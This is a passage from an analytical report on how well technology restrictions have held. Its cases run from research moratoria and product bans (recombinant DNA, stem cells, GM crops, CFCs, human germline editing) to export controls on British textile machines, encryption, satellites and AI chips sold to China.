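A shortage of an input therefore often raises the reward for making the same product in another way, while a ban on the product removes that reward. Some restrictions fall between the two because they cut off an input but leave the final product legal. Refrigerators, for example, stayed legal when governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, and Chinese companies can still sell AI services under American chip controls. The studies of cotton and farm labour are a better guide to restrictions like these than to a ban on a whole technology.

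### Results that would count against the theory

More patents for machines suited to Indian cotton support the theory only if the elasticity of substitution between Indian and American cotton was above 1. Under the theory, an elasticity below 1 would have led to more research on using the scarce American cotton. Without a separate estimate of the elasticity, either result could be made to fit. The economist Douglas Irwin estimated it at 1.96, and Hanlon's own estimates are above 5.5 but imprecise. Since all of these estimates are above 1, a fall in patents for Indian-cotton machines would have been evidence against the theory.

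The evidence on prices is a less secure test. The theory predicts that the relative price of the more plentiful cotton will eventually rise above its old level only if the elasticity is above 2. Irwin's estimate is just below 2, but Hanlon argues that Irwin's method makes it too low.

A shortage of farm workers should encourage inventions that replace workers and discourage inventions that make each worker more productive. If patents for working the soil had risen as much as patents for harvesting, it would have been hard to argue that inventors were responding to the need to save labour. Similarly, if countries without patent laws had shown the same mix of inventions as other countries, Moser would have had no evidence that legal protection affected what people chose to invent.

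The clean and dirty model assumes that everyone who leaves one kind of research immediately takes up the other. Evidence from the secrecy orders contradicts this, since firms that worked in only one field often stopped patenting instead. Some of their researchers may have joined other companies and continued inventing there, but Gross's data track firms, not individual researchers.

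## Research moratoria and product bans since the 1970s

Guilds and rulers mostly blocked machines to protect their income or power. Since the 1970s, scientists and governments have also restricted technologies because they feared people would get hurt or thought the work was wrong. The formal models of vested interests don't cover these restrictions, so the evidence has to come from individual cases. In some, researchers went elsewhere for money or permission, while in others almost nobody did the forbidden work anywhere.

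### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried about creating dangerous microbes. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked researchers around the world to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. It was narrower than the ban on all recombinant DNA experiments described in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, which made it easier to follow.

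In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to end the moratorium, which had lasted seven months, to match laboratory precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to keep the most dangerous experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines along these lines in June 1976. It began to relax them in 1978, but the rules are still stricter than before 1974.

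A local ban followed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a laboratory for riskier experiments. In July 1976 the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop such work while a board of residents studied the danger. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977.

The NIH guidelines had a clearer effect on where and how people worked than either moratorium did. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to copy the human insulin gene in bacteria, which required a level of containment that Harvard didn't have. In September 1978 the group took the experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, where it failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples (Stephen Hall, *Invisible Frontiers*, 1987). A rival team working with Genentech announced its success the same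 month. It had built the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and the guidelines were much less strict about synthetic DNA. The guidelines led one group to move its experiment abroad and made the other group's method more attractive, although Genentech's partners were experts in synthesising DNA and might have chosen that method anyway.

Biotechnology companies did not avoid Cambridge for long. Gilbert helped to found Biogen in Geneva in 1978, and it opened laboratories in Cambridge in the early 1980s. The city later became one of the world's largest centres of the industry. Its early rules may have helped because companies knew what to expect, but Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted them under any reasonable rules. Two pauses of about seven months each are also weak evidence of how long scientists would have put up with a ban.

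### Embryonic stem cells in the United States

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, using a method that destroys the embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing and share. States, companies and donors could still pay for work on new lines, but laboratories had to keep that work physically separate from anything federally funded. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

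Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much this policy reduced American research. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells from a government report and counted the later papers that cited them. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. As with stem cells, American scientists had made the breakthrough in that field in 1998 and it was just as fashionable, but nobody had restricted it. If American researchers fell behind foreign ones in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

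American follow-on work in stem cell research was 51 percent lower in 2001, 59 percent lower in 2002–03 and 29 percent lower in 2004–07, relative to foreign research and to the pattern in RNA interference. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for instance, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Other American institutions recovered only in part. Papers by Americans alone fell the most, while papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues declined only in 2001.

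The large drop in 2001 doesn't quite fit this account. Research usually takes at least six months to reach print, so work on most of that year's papers began before the August announcement. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election. If they are right, some of the damage came from the expectation of limits rather than the limits themselves.

The comparison with foreign laboratories also can't separate American losses from foreign gains. Suppose American and foreign scientists would each have published 100 papers without the policy. A 40 percent gap could mean that Americans published 60 papers and foreign scientists published 100, with no leakage. It could also mean that Americans published 72 and foreign scientists published 120. In that case, the United States lost 28 papers and other countries gained 20, a leakage rate of 71 percent.

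Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists had a 34 percent share, the same as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also describe the American contribution as consistently high over the decade.

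The two results can be reconciled. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the years in which Furman and colleagues found the largest losses hardly affect a total for the whole decade. The measures also differ, since many papers that cite stem cell research do not report experiments on embryonic cells. American research probably started late and then caught up.

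Stem cell research also changed location. Several states began to fund it, and by 2007 they were providing $250 million a year. California came to produce 30 percent of the American papers and Massachusetts 12 percent, while output declined in states that never funded the research. Almost 30 percent of American papers had foreign co-authors. American stem cell scientists worked with colleagues in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in countries with restrictive ones. In the other two fields, the ratio was 1.5.

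The clearest evidence of relocation comes from the creation of new cell lines, the work Bush had meant to discourage. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the American share of this work fell by about 6 percent relative to the rest of the field. The share held by countries with permissive rules rose, by nearly 18 percent in 2002–05. But creating new lines accounted for less than a tenth of the papers, so the overall effect was small.

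Countries that restricted the research itself, not just one source of funding, had much larger losses. Germany, Japan, France and seven other countries with restrictive laws or customs produced 11 percent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 25 to 28 percent of papers in the comparison fields. Not all of that difference moved abroad. Shares add up to 100 percent, so the other countries' share would have risen even if they had published the same number of papers as before.

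### Induced stem cells as a substitute

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported that he had turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 both his laboratory and Thomson's did the same with human cells. Making these induced stem cells does not require an embryo. Yamanaka has said that he wanted to avoid destroying embryos, so the ethical objections probably influenced what he worked on. The American funding limit is less likely to have influenced him, since he worked in Japan.

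At first, induced stem cells did not replace embryonic ones in research. Christopher Scott and his co-authors analysed more than 2,000 papers published between 2007 and 2010 (Stanford Medicine, *Policies aimed at curtailing embryonic stem cell research would also hurt iPS*, 2011). *Democracy Derived?* (Scott, McCormick and colleagues, 2011) concluded that the two kinds of cell were complementary, and that banning funding for embryonic cells might harm research on induced ones. The theory of directed technical change predicts the same harm when two technologies are complements.

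The relationship between induced and embryonic cell research may have changed as induced cells improved. *Corneal Endothelial-like Cells Derived from Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells for Cell Therapy*, a review of one medical use, counts 67 papers on induced cells in 2006 and about 3,100 a year in 2020–22. But it gives no matching count for embryonic research, and the American limit had ended more than ten years before 2020.

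### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998, though no law required it to. In 1999 several governments, including France, Italy and Denmark, declared that they would hold up approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The freeze ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed a company to sell a modified sweetcorn as food. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled on complaints by the United States, Canada and Argentina, and found that the EU had caused undue delay.

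Imports recovered, but cultivation in Europe did not. European farmers grow modified maize on about 0.1 million hectares, while American farmers grow modified crops on more than 70 million. European livestock eat large amounts of modified soya from North and South America. Most of that soya would have been grown abroad anyway, because American farmers had taken up modified crops before the freeze began.

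Some companies moved their research on genetically modified crops from Europe to the United States. In a survey the European Commission published in 2003, about three-fifths of the companies had cancelled research projects on genetically modified organisms in the previous four years. In 2004 the Swiss company Syngenta announced that it would transfer its work on modified crops from Jealott's Hill in England to North Carolina. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to the same state in 2012 and cut about 140 jobs in Europe. BASF said that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology.

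This is better evidence of relocation than the histories of the sewing machine or the motor car, because identifiable laboratories closed while their owners expanded elsewhere, and BASF gave its reasons. But the companies' largest customers were in America, which would have attracted some of the research anyway. BASF also cited public attitudes as much as the rules, and looser rules would not have made Europeans want the crops.

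European resistance also held the technology back abroad. Monsanto shelved its modified wheat in 2004, partly because North American farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their grain. Robert Paarlberg argues in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European influence also discouraged African governments from approving modified crops. The leakage rate for wheat may well have been negative, even though it was positive for company laboratories.

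### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 made it a complete ban. Production and consumption fell by more than 80 percent within a decade.

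Members of the Montreal Protocol discouraged relocation by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and threatening to ban those countries' goods made with CFCs. A chemical company had little to gain by moving to a country outside the treaty, since it would have lost most of its customers. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and a fund paid for by richer countries covered their costs.

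Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the Montreal Protocol also led to new inventions. She counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of the 14 molecules experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. After the treaty, patents on these substitutes rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent relative to other industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. The estimates were smaller, at about 135 and 180 percent, when she instead compared the substitutes with a weighted mix of chemicals chosen to match their earlier trend.

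Dugoua finds that patents on CFC substitutes rose gradually after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and that the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed. The gradual rise is therefore evidence against the common belief that the treaty succeeded only because substitutes already existed.

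Sceptics are partly right about the cheaper cuts, which companies could make by recycling CFCs, using them more efficiently, or replacing aerosol cans with pump sprays. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but the ban did little for research on the 14 molecules, presumably because pump sprays were good enough. Cuts were harder in refrigeration and air conditioning. Chemists had known about the molecules for decades, but they didn't know whether the molecules were safe or how to redesign equipment to use them.

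Dugoua also considered whether worried consumers, rather than the treaty, had pushed companies to act, since news of the ozone hole spread at about the same time. This is unlikely, because patents rose about as much for molecules that companies didn't use in consumer products. Companies may also have expected strict national laws even without a treaty, which is harder to rule out. And if experts picked some of the 14 molecules because researchers were already working hard on them, the figures overstate the increase.

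Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. Some producers also cheated. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries declared almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there took action.

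### Reproductive cloning and germline editing

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many governments soon outlawed cloning human babies, including Britain's in 2001. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States still has no federal law against cloning babies, though several states ban it. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby anywhere.

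Human cloning may be easy to block, because few people want a cloned child and the technique often fails. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned in the same way as Dolly the sheep. They had implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy babies. Fertility clinics offer most couples a safer way to have a child. The laws and widespread disgust may have prevented some attempts at human cloning, but there might have been very few without them.

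Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists showed how to use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In 2015, the organisers of an international meeting declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

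Chinese guidelines had prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos since 2003 but carried no serious penalty. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the following year. Chinese investigators found that he had evaded oversight and used a forged ethics certificate, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. A criminal law that took effect in 2021 allows up to seven years in prison for implanting edited embryos.

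A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials of the practice. But in November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a Californian company that wants to edit embryos to prevent disease, had looked into working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates.

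No other births had come to light by late 2025, but an edited child looks like any other, and the twins became known largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition. A doctor who wanted money instead might have kept quiet. The prohibition has probably held fairly well, since many laboratories have the skills to break it and only one is known to have done so. That judgement is less certain than the equivalent one for CFCs, which anyone with the right instruments can measure in the air.

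### How the collections of cases were made

Matthijs Maas and AI Impacts have both collected cases of technological restraint to judge whether people could hold back AI. The value of these collections depends on how the cases were chosen and classified.

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay sorts its examples by apparent cause. Some technologies were delayed by factors such as mistaken beliefs about the law, bureaucratic rivalry, or earlier investment in a different approach. Governments considered others and then dropped them. These include Edward Teller's proposal for a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, an early Soviet computer network, and the radiological weapons, known as "death dust", that three countries gave up. Maas calls these candidate cases and describes the research as work in progress. The essay gives no rule for deciding which cases belong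 on the list or for separating danger from cost as a motive.

Both problems affect what we can conclude from the list. It includes the supposed Japanese ban on guns. It also includes nuclear-powered aircraft, although Maas says they were abandoned because of cost as well as risk. Planners drop most of their ambitious projects, so an abandoned weapon is not always a case of restraint.

AI Impacts is more selective, counting as "resisted technological temptations" only cases in which the feared harm would mostly have fallen on others. It found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then chose promising ones. It planned to answer a standard set of questions about each, including how much value people gave up and why, but in October 2023 it still listed the guide with those questions as forthcoming.

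By then AI Impacts had investigated three cases: geoengineering, which it estimates could be worth trillions of dollars a year by mid-century; nuclear power, which some countries have banned or made very expensive; and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It had listed CFCs, genetically modified crops and the genetic engineering of humans as plausible cases but had not yet studied them.

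AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from three cases that small scientific communities can strongly influence a technology while it is young. For years climate scientists hardly studied geoengineering, and opposition to experiments kept anyone from showing whether it was safe. In 2006 the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Evidently, a norm that depends on a few respected people can disappear quickly when they change their minds.

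Limits on use can also slow development. Until about 1970, nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them. Then regulation and protest raised costs and reduced construction. Engineers had fewer chances to learn, so nuclear power stayed expensive, which gave people another reason not to build plants. Regulators add to the delay because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something good.

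According to AI Impacts, the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is that a technology can be worth a trillion dollars to the world but very little to anyone in a position to build it. For example, vaccine companies might have saved many lives by running challenge trials for Covid-19, but it isn't clear that they would have earned much more.

### Does progress catch up after a pause?

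A temporary ban would achieve less if progress jumped back to its old trend afterwards, which could happen if the inputs to the technology kept improving during the ban. People who discuss pausing AI call this jump the result of an overhang. Suppose a fixed budget buys twice as much computing power every two years. After a five-year pause, a developer with the same budget could buy almost six times as much as at the start, and might make several years' progress very quickly.

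A researcher at AI Impacts looked for other technologies in which steady progress paused and then quickly returned to its earlier trend. In a good example, something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, would have caused the pause, and better inputs would explain the recovery. The researcher went through several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of sudden progress and from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on cost and production. The researcher also considered products that governments had banned and later made legal again.

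Only the land speed record came close. Drivers set no records between 1939 and 1947 and made little progress until 1963, while the aircraft industry developed the jet engine. Jet-powered cars then raised the record rapidly for two years, although they didn't quite reach the pre-war trend. The graph for optical fibre had the right shape, but the pause came from a technical problem, because the next generation needed three changes at once. The researcher found no usable cost figures for alcohol before and after Prohibition. Americans drank less after it ended in 1933 than before it began, so a sharp fall in cost seems unlikely.

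The lack of examples has several plausible explanations. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as they did with recombinant DNA. Investors lose interest, and students choose other careers. Makers of the input may also improve it more slowly after losing an important customer. If the pause in the computing example stretched each doubling to four years, the developer would end up with about 2.4 times as much computing power instead of six times as much.

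The search is good evidence that overhangs are uncommon, but weaker evidence about a pause that everyone expects to end completely on a fixed date, because hardly any technology in the graphs went through one. Progress that catches up over ten or fifteen years would also be hard to spot by eye.

### Why some blocks held

| Restriction | Who could do the work | How visible it was | Alternatives | Shared norm | What happened |
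|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky DNA experiments, 1974–75 | a small number of laboratories | moderate | other experiments | strong among researchers | held for seven months |
| US funding for new stem cell lines, 2001–09 | few laboratories at first, many later | high for federal grants | older lines, later induced cells | weak among researchers | private and state money, foreign partners |
| Modified crops in Europe since 1998 | a few large companies | high | ordinary seed | strong in Europe, weak in the Americas | little cultivation in Europe, some laboratories moved |
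| CFCs since 1987 | a few large companies | high, even from the air | developed mostly after the treaty | almost worldwide | nearly ended |
| Cloned babies since the late 1990s | many laboratories in principle | low | fertility treatment | almost worldwide | no confirmed case |
| Edited babies | many laboratories | low | testing embryos before pregnancy | widespread | three known children |

Having few producers makes a rule easier to enforce but doesn't stop them from leaving. CFCs and genetically modified crops both came from a few large companies, but how many countries the rules covered mattered more than the number of companies. The crop companies could move to a large market that welcomed them, while the chemical companies had nowhere comparable to go once nearly every country had joined the Montreal Protocol.

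Visibility was also of limited use without the authority to act. Officials could easily see who received a federal grant or grew a modified crop, but they had no authority over private laboratories or foreign fields. Detection helped with CFC-11 because China had already promised to stop making it. Cloning a person would be easy to hide, yet there is no sign that anyone has done it.

People were less tempted to break a rule when it left them a good alternative. European farmers could keep planting ordinary maize. American stem cell scientists had a poor alternative, because mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, making them of little use for treating patients. Those scientists also disagreed with the policy, and many looked for ways around it. The researchers who paused work on recombinant DNA, by contrast, had proposed the moratorium themselves.

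None of the six technologies offered much military advantage, so their record may be a poor guide to technologies that do. Governments have usually regulated satellites and encryption, for example, through export controls. Biological weapons are a harder test of a ban. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly expanded its programme, even using the new methods of genetic engineering. The norm against these weapons was nearly universal, but the convention had no inspectors, and Soviet leaders thought the weapons were worth having.

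Six cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one of so many features. The cases also differ in how much failure people could tolerate. Damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount of gas, so a few factories secretly making CFC-11 delayed the layer's recovery only slightly. He Jiankui's experiment was much smaller, but for anyone who believed that no edited child should ever be born, the prohibition failed with the first birth.

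## Export controls from British textile machines to AI chips

A government that controls exports of a technology wants its own people to keep using it while foreigners go without. The foreigners may have to wait, build their own version, or buy from somebody else, and often they do a little of each. The controls also hurt the exporting country, because its companies lose customers and may gain competitors.

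### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled British workers for foreign employers. An artisan abroad who ignored an official warning to come home lost the right to inherit property in Britain. From 1750, a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison for each worker recruited. Acts passed between 1774 and 1786 banned the export of machines and tools for the textile and metal trades, and of equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods.

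The historian David Jeremy studied the last six decades of these bans in *Damming the Flood* (1977), using the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement. He concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and, despite officials' ingenuity, impossible to enforce. Emigrants could lie about their occupations. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, wrote home in 1817 that customs officers there had asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England. He amused them by quoting a satirical poem to the effect that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it.

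Smugglers had little trouble with machines either. They loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's article. Britain's diplomats rarely identified offenders abroad. The consul in Philadelphia was an exception, and he once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants couldn't intercept them.

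Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824. From 1825 the Board of Trade licensed some machines for export, including machine tools, but it generally refused licences for spinning machinery. A foreign workshop could therefore buy British tools and use them to build the forbidden machines. Machine makers wanted the remaining ban lifted. Many cotton manufacturers favoured free trade in most other things but wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that many industrialists thought the bans shrank their market and encouraged other countries to develop their own machinery. Parliament repealed the machinery ban in 1843.

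### How much the British bans delayed other countries

The technology did leave Britain. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* recounts how John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who had supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent decades obtaining English samples, tools and workers for the French government. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, sailed to America in 1789 posing as a farm labourer. Merchants in Rhode Island already owned copies of these machines but couldn't get them to work properly. Slater had brought no drawings, but by the end of 1790 he had a mill running at Pawtucket.

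Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771. A German merchant had one near Düsseldorf by 1784, and Slater's American mill followed in 1790. The bans could have caused at most these delays of 13 and 19 years. Arkwright's patents and secrecy also slowed the spread of his machines within Britain, and the Americans spent eight of those years fighting a war of independence. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* explains the timing of the transfer to Philadelphia by market forces and technical constraints, as well as by efforts to help or hinder it.

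France is the best evidence that the bans mattered less than demand for the machines. The spinning jenny, a simpler machine than Arkwright's, reached France within a few years of its invention in the 1760s. By about 1790 France had some 900 jennies and Britain 20,000. The economic historian Robert Allen attributes the difference to wages. By his estimate, a jenny returned 38 percent a year on its cost in England but only 2.5 percent in France, where labour was cheaper. Other historians dispute his figures, but lack of access to the jenny can hardly explain the difference, because France already had it.

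Foreigners could also legally buy British yarn. The economist Réka Juhász studied what happened when the Napoleonic Wars disrupted that trade. The wars made British goods much more expensive in some parts of the French Empire than in others, and mechanised spinning grew more where British yarn became harder to get. Cheap British yarn had apparently held back French spinning more than the machinery ban had. This resembles the modern argument that selling a rival the finished product keeps the rival dependent.

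The machine makers were only partly right to fear that the ban would create foreign competitors. While it lasted, American, French and Belgian firms learned to build textile machinery, and British firms lost decades of sales. But after the ban ended in 1843, British firms, led by Platt Brothers of Oldham, dominated world exports of textile machinery until the First World War.

### Encryption software

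In the early 1990s the United States classed encryption software as a munition. Companies could readily export it only with short keys, usually of 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser by trying keys on some 120 computers for about eight days. American customers could get a 128-bit version, which would have taken about 300 trillion trillion times as long to break this way.

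Strong encryption was readily available abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP appeared in 1991 and soon spread overseas, and federal investigators spent three years considering whether to charge him. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters later published the source code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it into a computer. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms.

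A count of products doesn't show how many people bought them, or whether the foreign companies owed their sales to the American rules. One case of relocation is clear, though. Two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, had written a free version of the encryption that web browsers use. In 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, hired them to run an Australian subsidiary that could sell the strong encryption products RSA wasn't allowed to export from California. In 1996 the National Research Council estimated that American companies were losing at least a few hundred million dollars a year in sales.

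The controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption, since most people use whatever comes with their software, and most of the world's popular software was American. Public records are not enough to judge how much American intelligence gained from this. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000, but the weak encryption settings made for export remained in old software. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many web servers, including American ones, use those settings.

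### Communications satellites

Satellites are much harder to copy than software. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch, and American engineers helped investigate the crash. Congress concluded that the engineers' advice might improve Chinese missiles. From March 1999 it put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, which in practice stopped China from launching any satellite with American parts.

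The French-Italian company that became Thales Alenia Space responded with a satellite it advertised as free of parts covered by the American rules. Chinese rockets launched several from 2005 onward. But an American supplier had misclassified some of the components and paid $8 million in 2013 to settle the case. Thales Alenia then dropped the product. Chinese buyers had found another seller, but it still depended on American components. China also built its own communications satellites and sold them to Nigeria and Venezuela. It was already working on them before 1999, so the controls may have sped up that work but did not start it.

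*The Economist* reported in 2008 that America's share of commercial satellite-making had fallen from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent. This fall, which critics often cite, overstates the effect of export controls. The world's operators order only a few dozen large satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can move the share by many points. The telecommunications bust after 2000 also hit American manufacturers hard, and European governments supported their own manufacturers. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, companies attributed between about $1 billion and $2 billion in lost sales over four years to export controls. Companies that want looser rules have a reason to give high figures, so even this modest estimate may be too high. The government moved most commercial satellites back to a more lenient list in 2014 but kept the ban on exporting them to China.

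### The chip controls on China since 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Earlier policy had been to stay a set distance ahead, according to CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* The first controls came within weeks of Sullivan's statement. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives the dates of the first three rounds below.

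| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to sell China the best AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | New limits catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just below the old ones |
| December 2024 | More chip-making tools covered, and the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing; the Trump administration announces in May that it won't enforce it |
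| January 2026 | Officials may approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China; a new rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad |

Regulators score each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Nvidia's A100, its best chip when officials drew up the first rule, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992. The later H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, to stay under the limit.

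The United States can enforce its export controls on foreign manufacturers because chipmaking has several chokepoints, which are essential inputs that few suppliers make. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits. Nearly every advanced chip factory also relies on American tools, and American law applies to chips that foreigners make with them. The Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of their own tools. Britain had no such leverage over other countries in the nineteenth century, because a good mechanic with a set of machine tools could build a spinning machine almost anywhere.

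Policy has nevertheless been erratic. President Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China but had the chips routed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced without explanation that it was no longer shipping them.

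### Smuggled chips and rented computers

Chinese companies never relied only on licensed sales. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. The range is wide because so little is known about the trade.

Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in foreign data centres. In the newsletter essay *AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) writes that this route became more popular after a crackdown on smuggling about a year earlier. Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power outside China, and that power was vital for training its Kimi K3 model. The controls had moved the computing for Chinese AI development to Southeast Asia, while the researchers stayed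 in China.

The November 2026 rule targets this arrangement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100 chips. Networked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked buildings. Advanced chips also need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

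Parekh reports that Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Each tightening of the controls has closed a gap that Chinese buyers had started using after the previous one. Some buyers will probably try to rent chips through intermediaries that hide who the customer is, and the word "know" in the rule leaves a gap for providers who don't check who their customers are.

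Developers can also get more out of the chips they are allowed to buy. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites the Chinese company Tencent, which used H20 chips for its Hunyuan-Large model, and concludes that more efficient methods have eroded the advantage the controls gave the United States. Its subtitle goes too far in calling such controls futile, because American developers can use the same methods on more and better chips.

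### What the economic studies find

Economists have struggled to study the effects on China because the controls cover few products and companies that work on sensitive technology tend to keep quiet about it. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) note that there is little evidence on the finances of the companies affected. Most studies use the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations that American suppliers need permission to sell controlled goods to. It named three Chinese firms in 2010 and 345 in 2022, so most of these studies concern restrictions that began before the chip controls.

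*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that firms placed on the list later produced fewer and less valuable patents. The losses were smaller for firms that already had many patents and for firms in industries where Chinese technology was close to American technology. Sanctions in a field also reduced patents at American firms with Chinese collaborators. This suggests that losing collaborators hurt the listed firms, as did losing access to goods.

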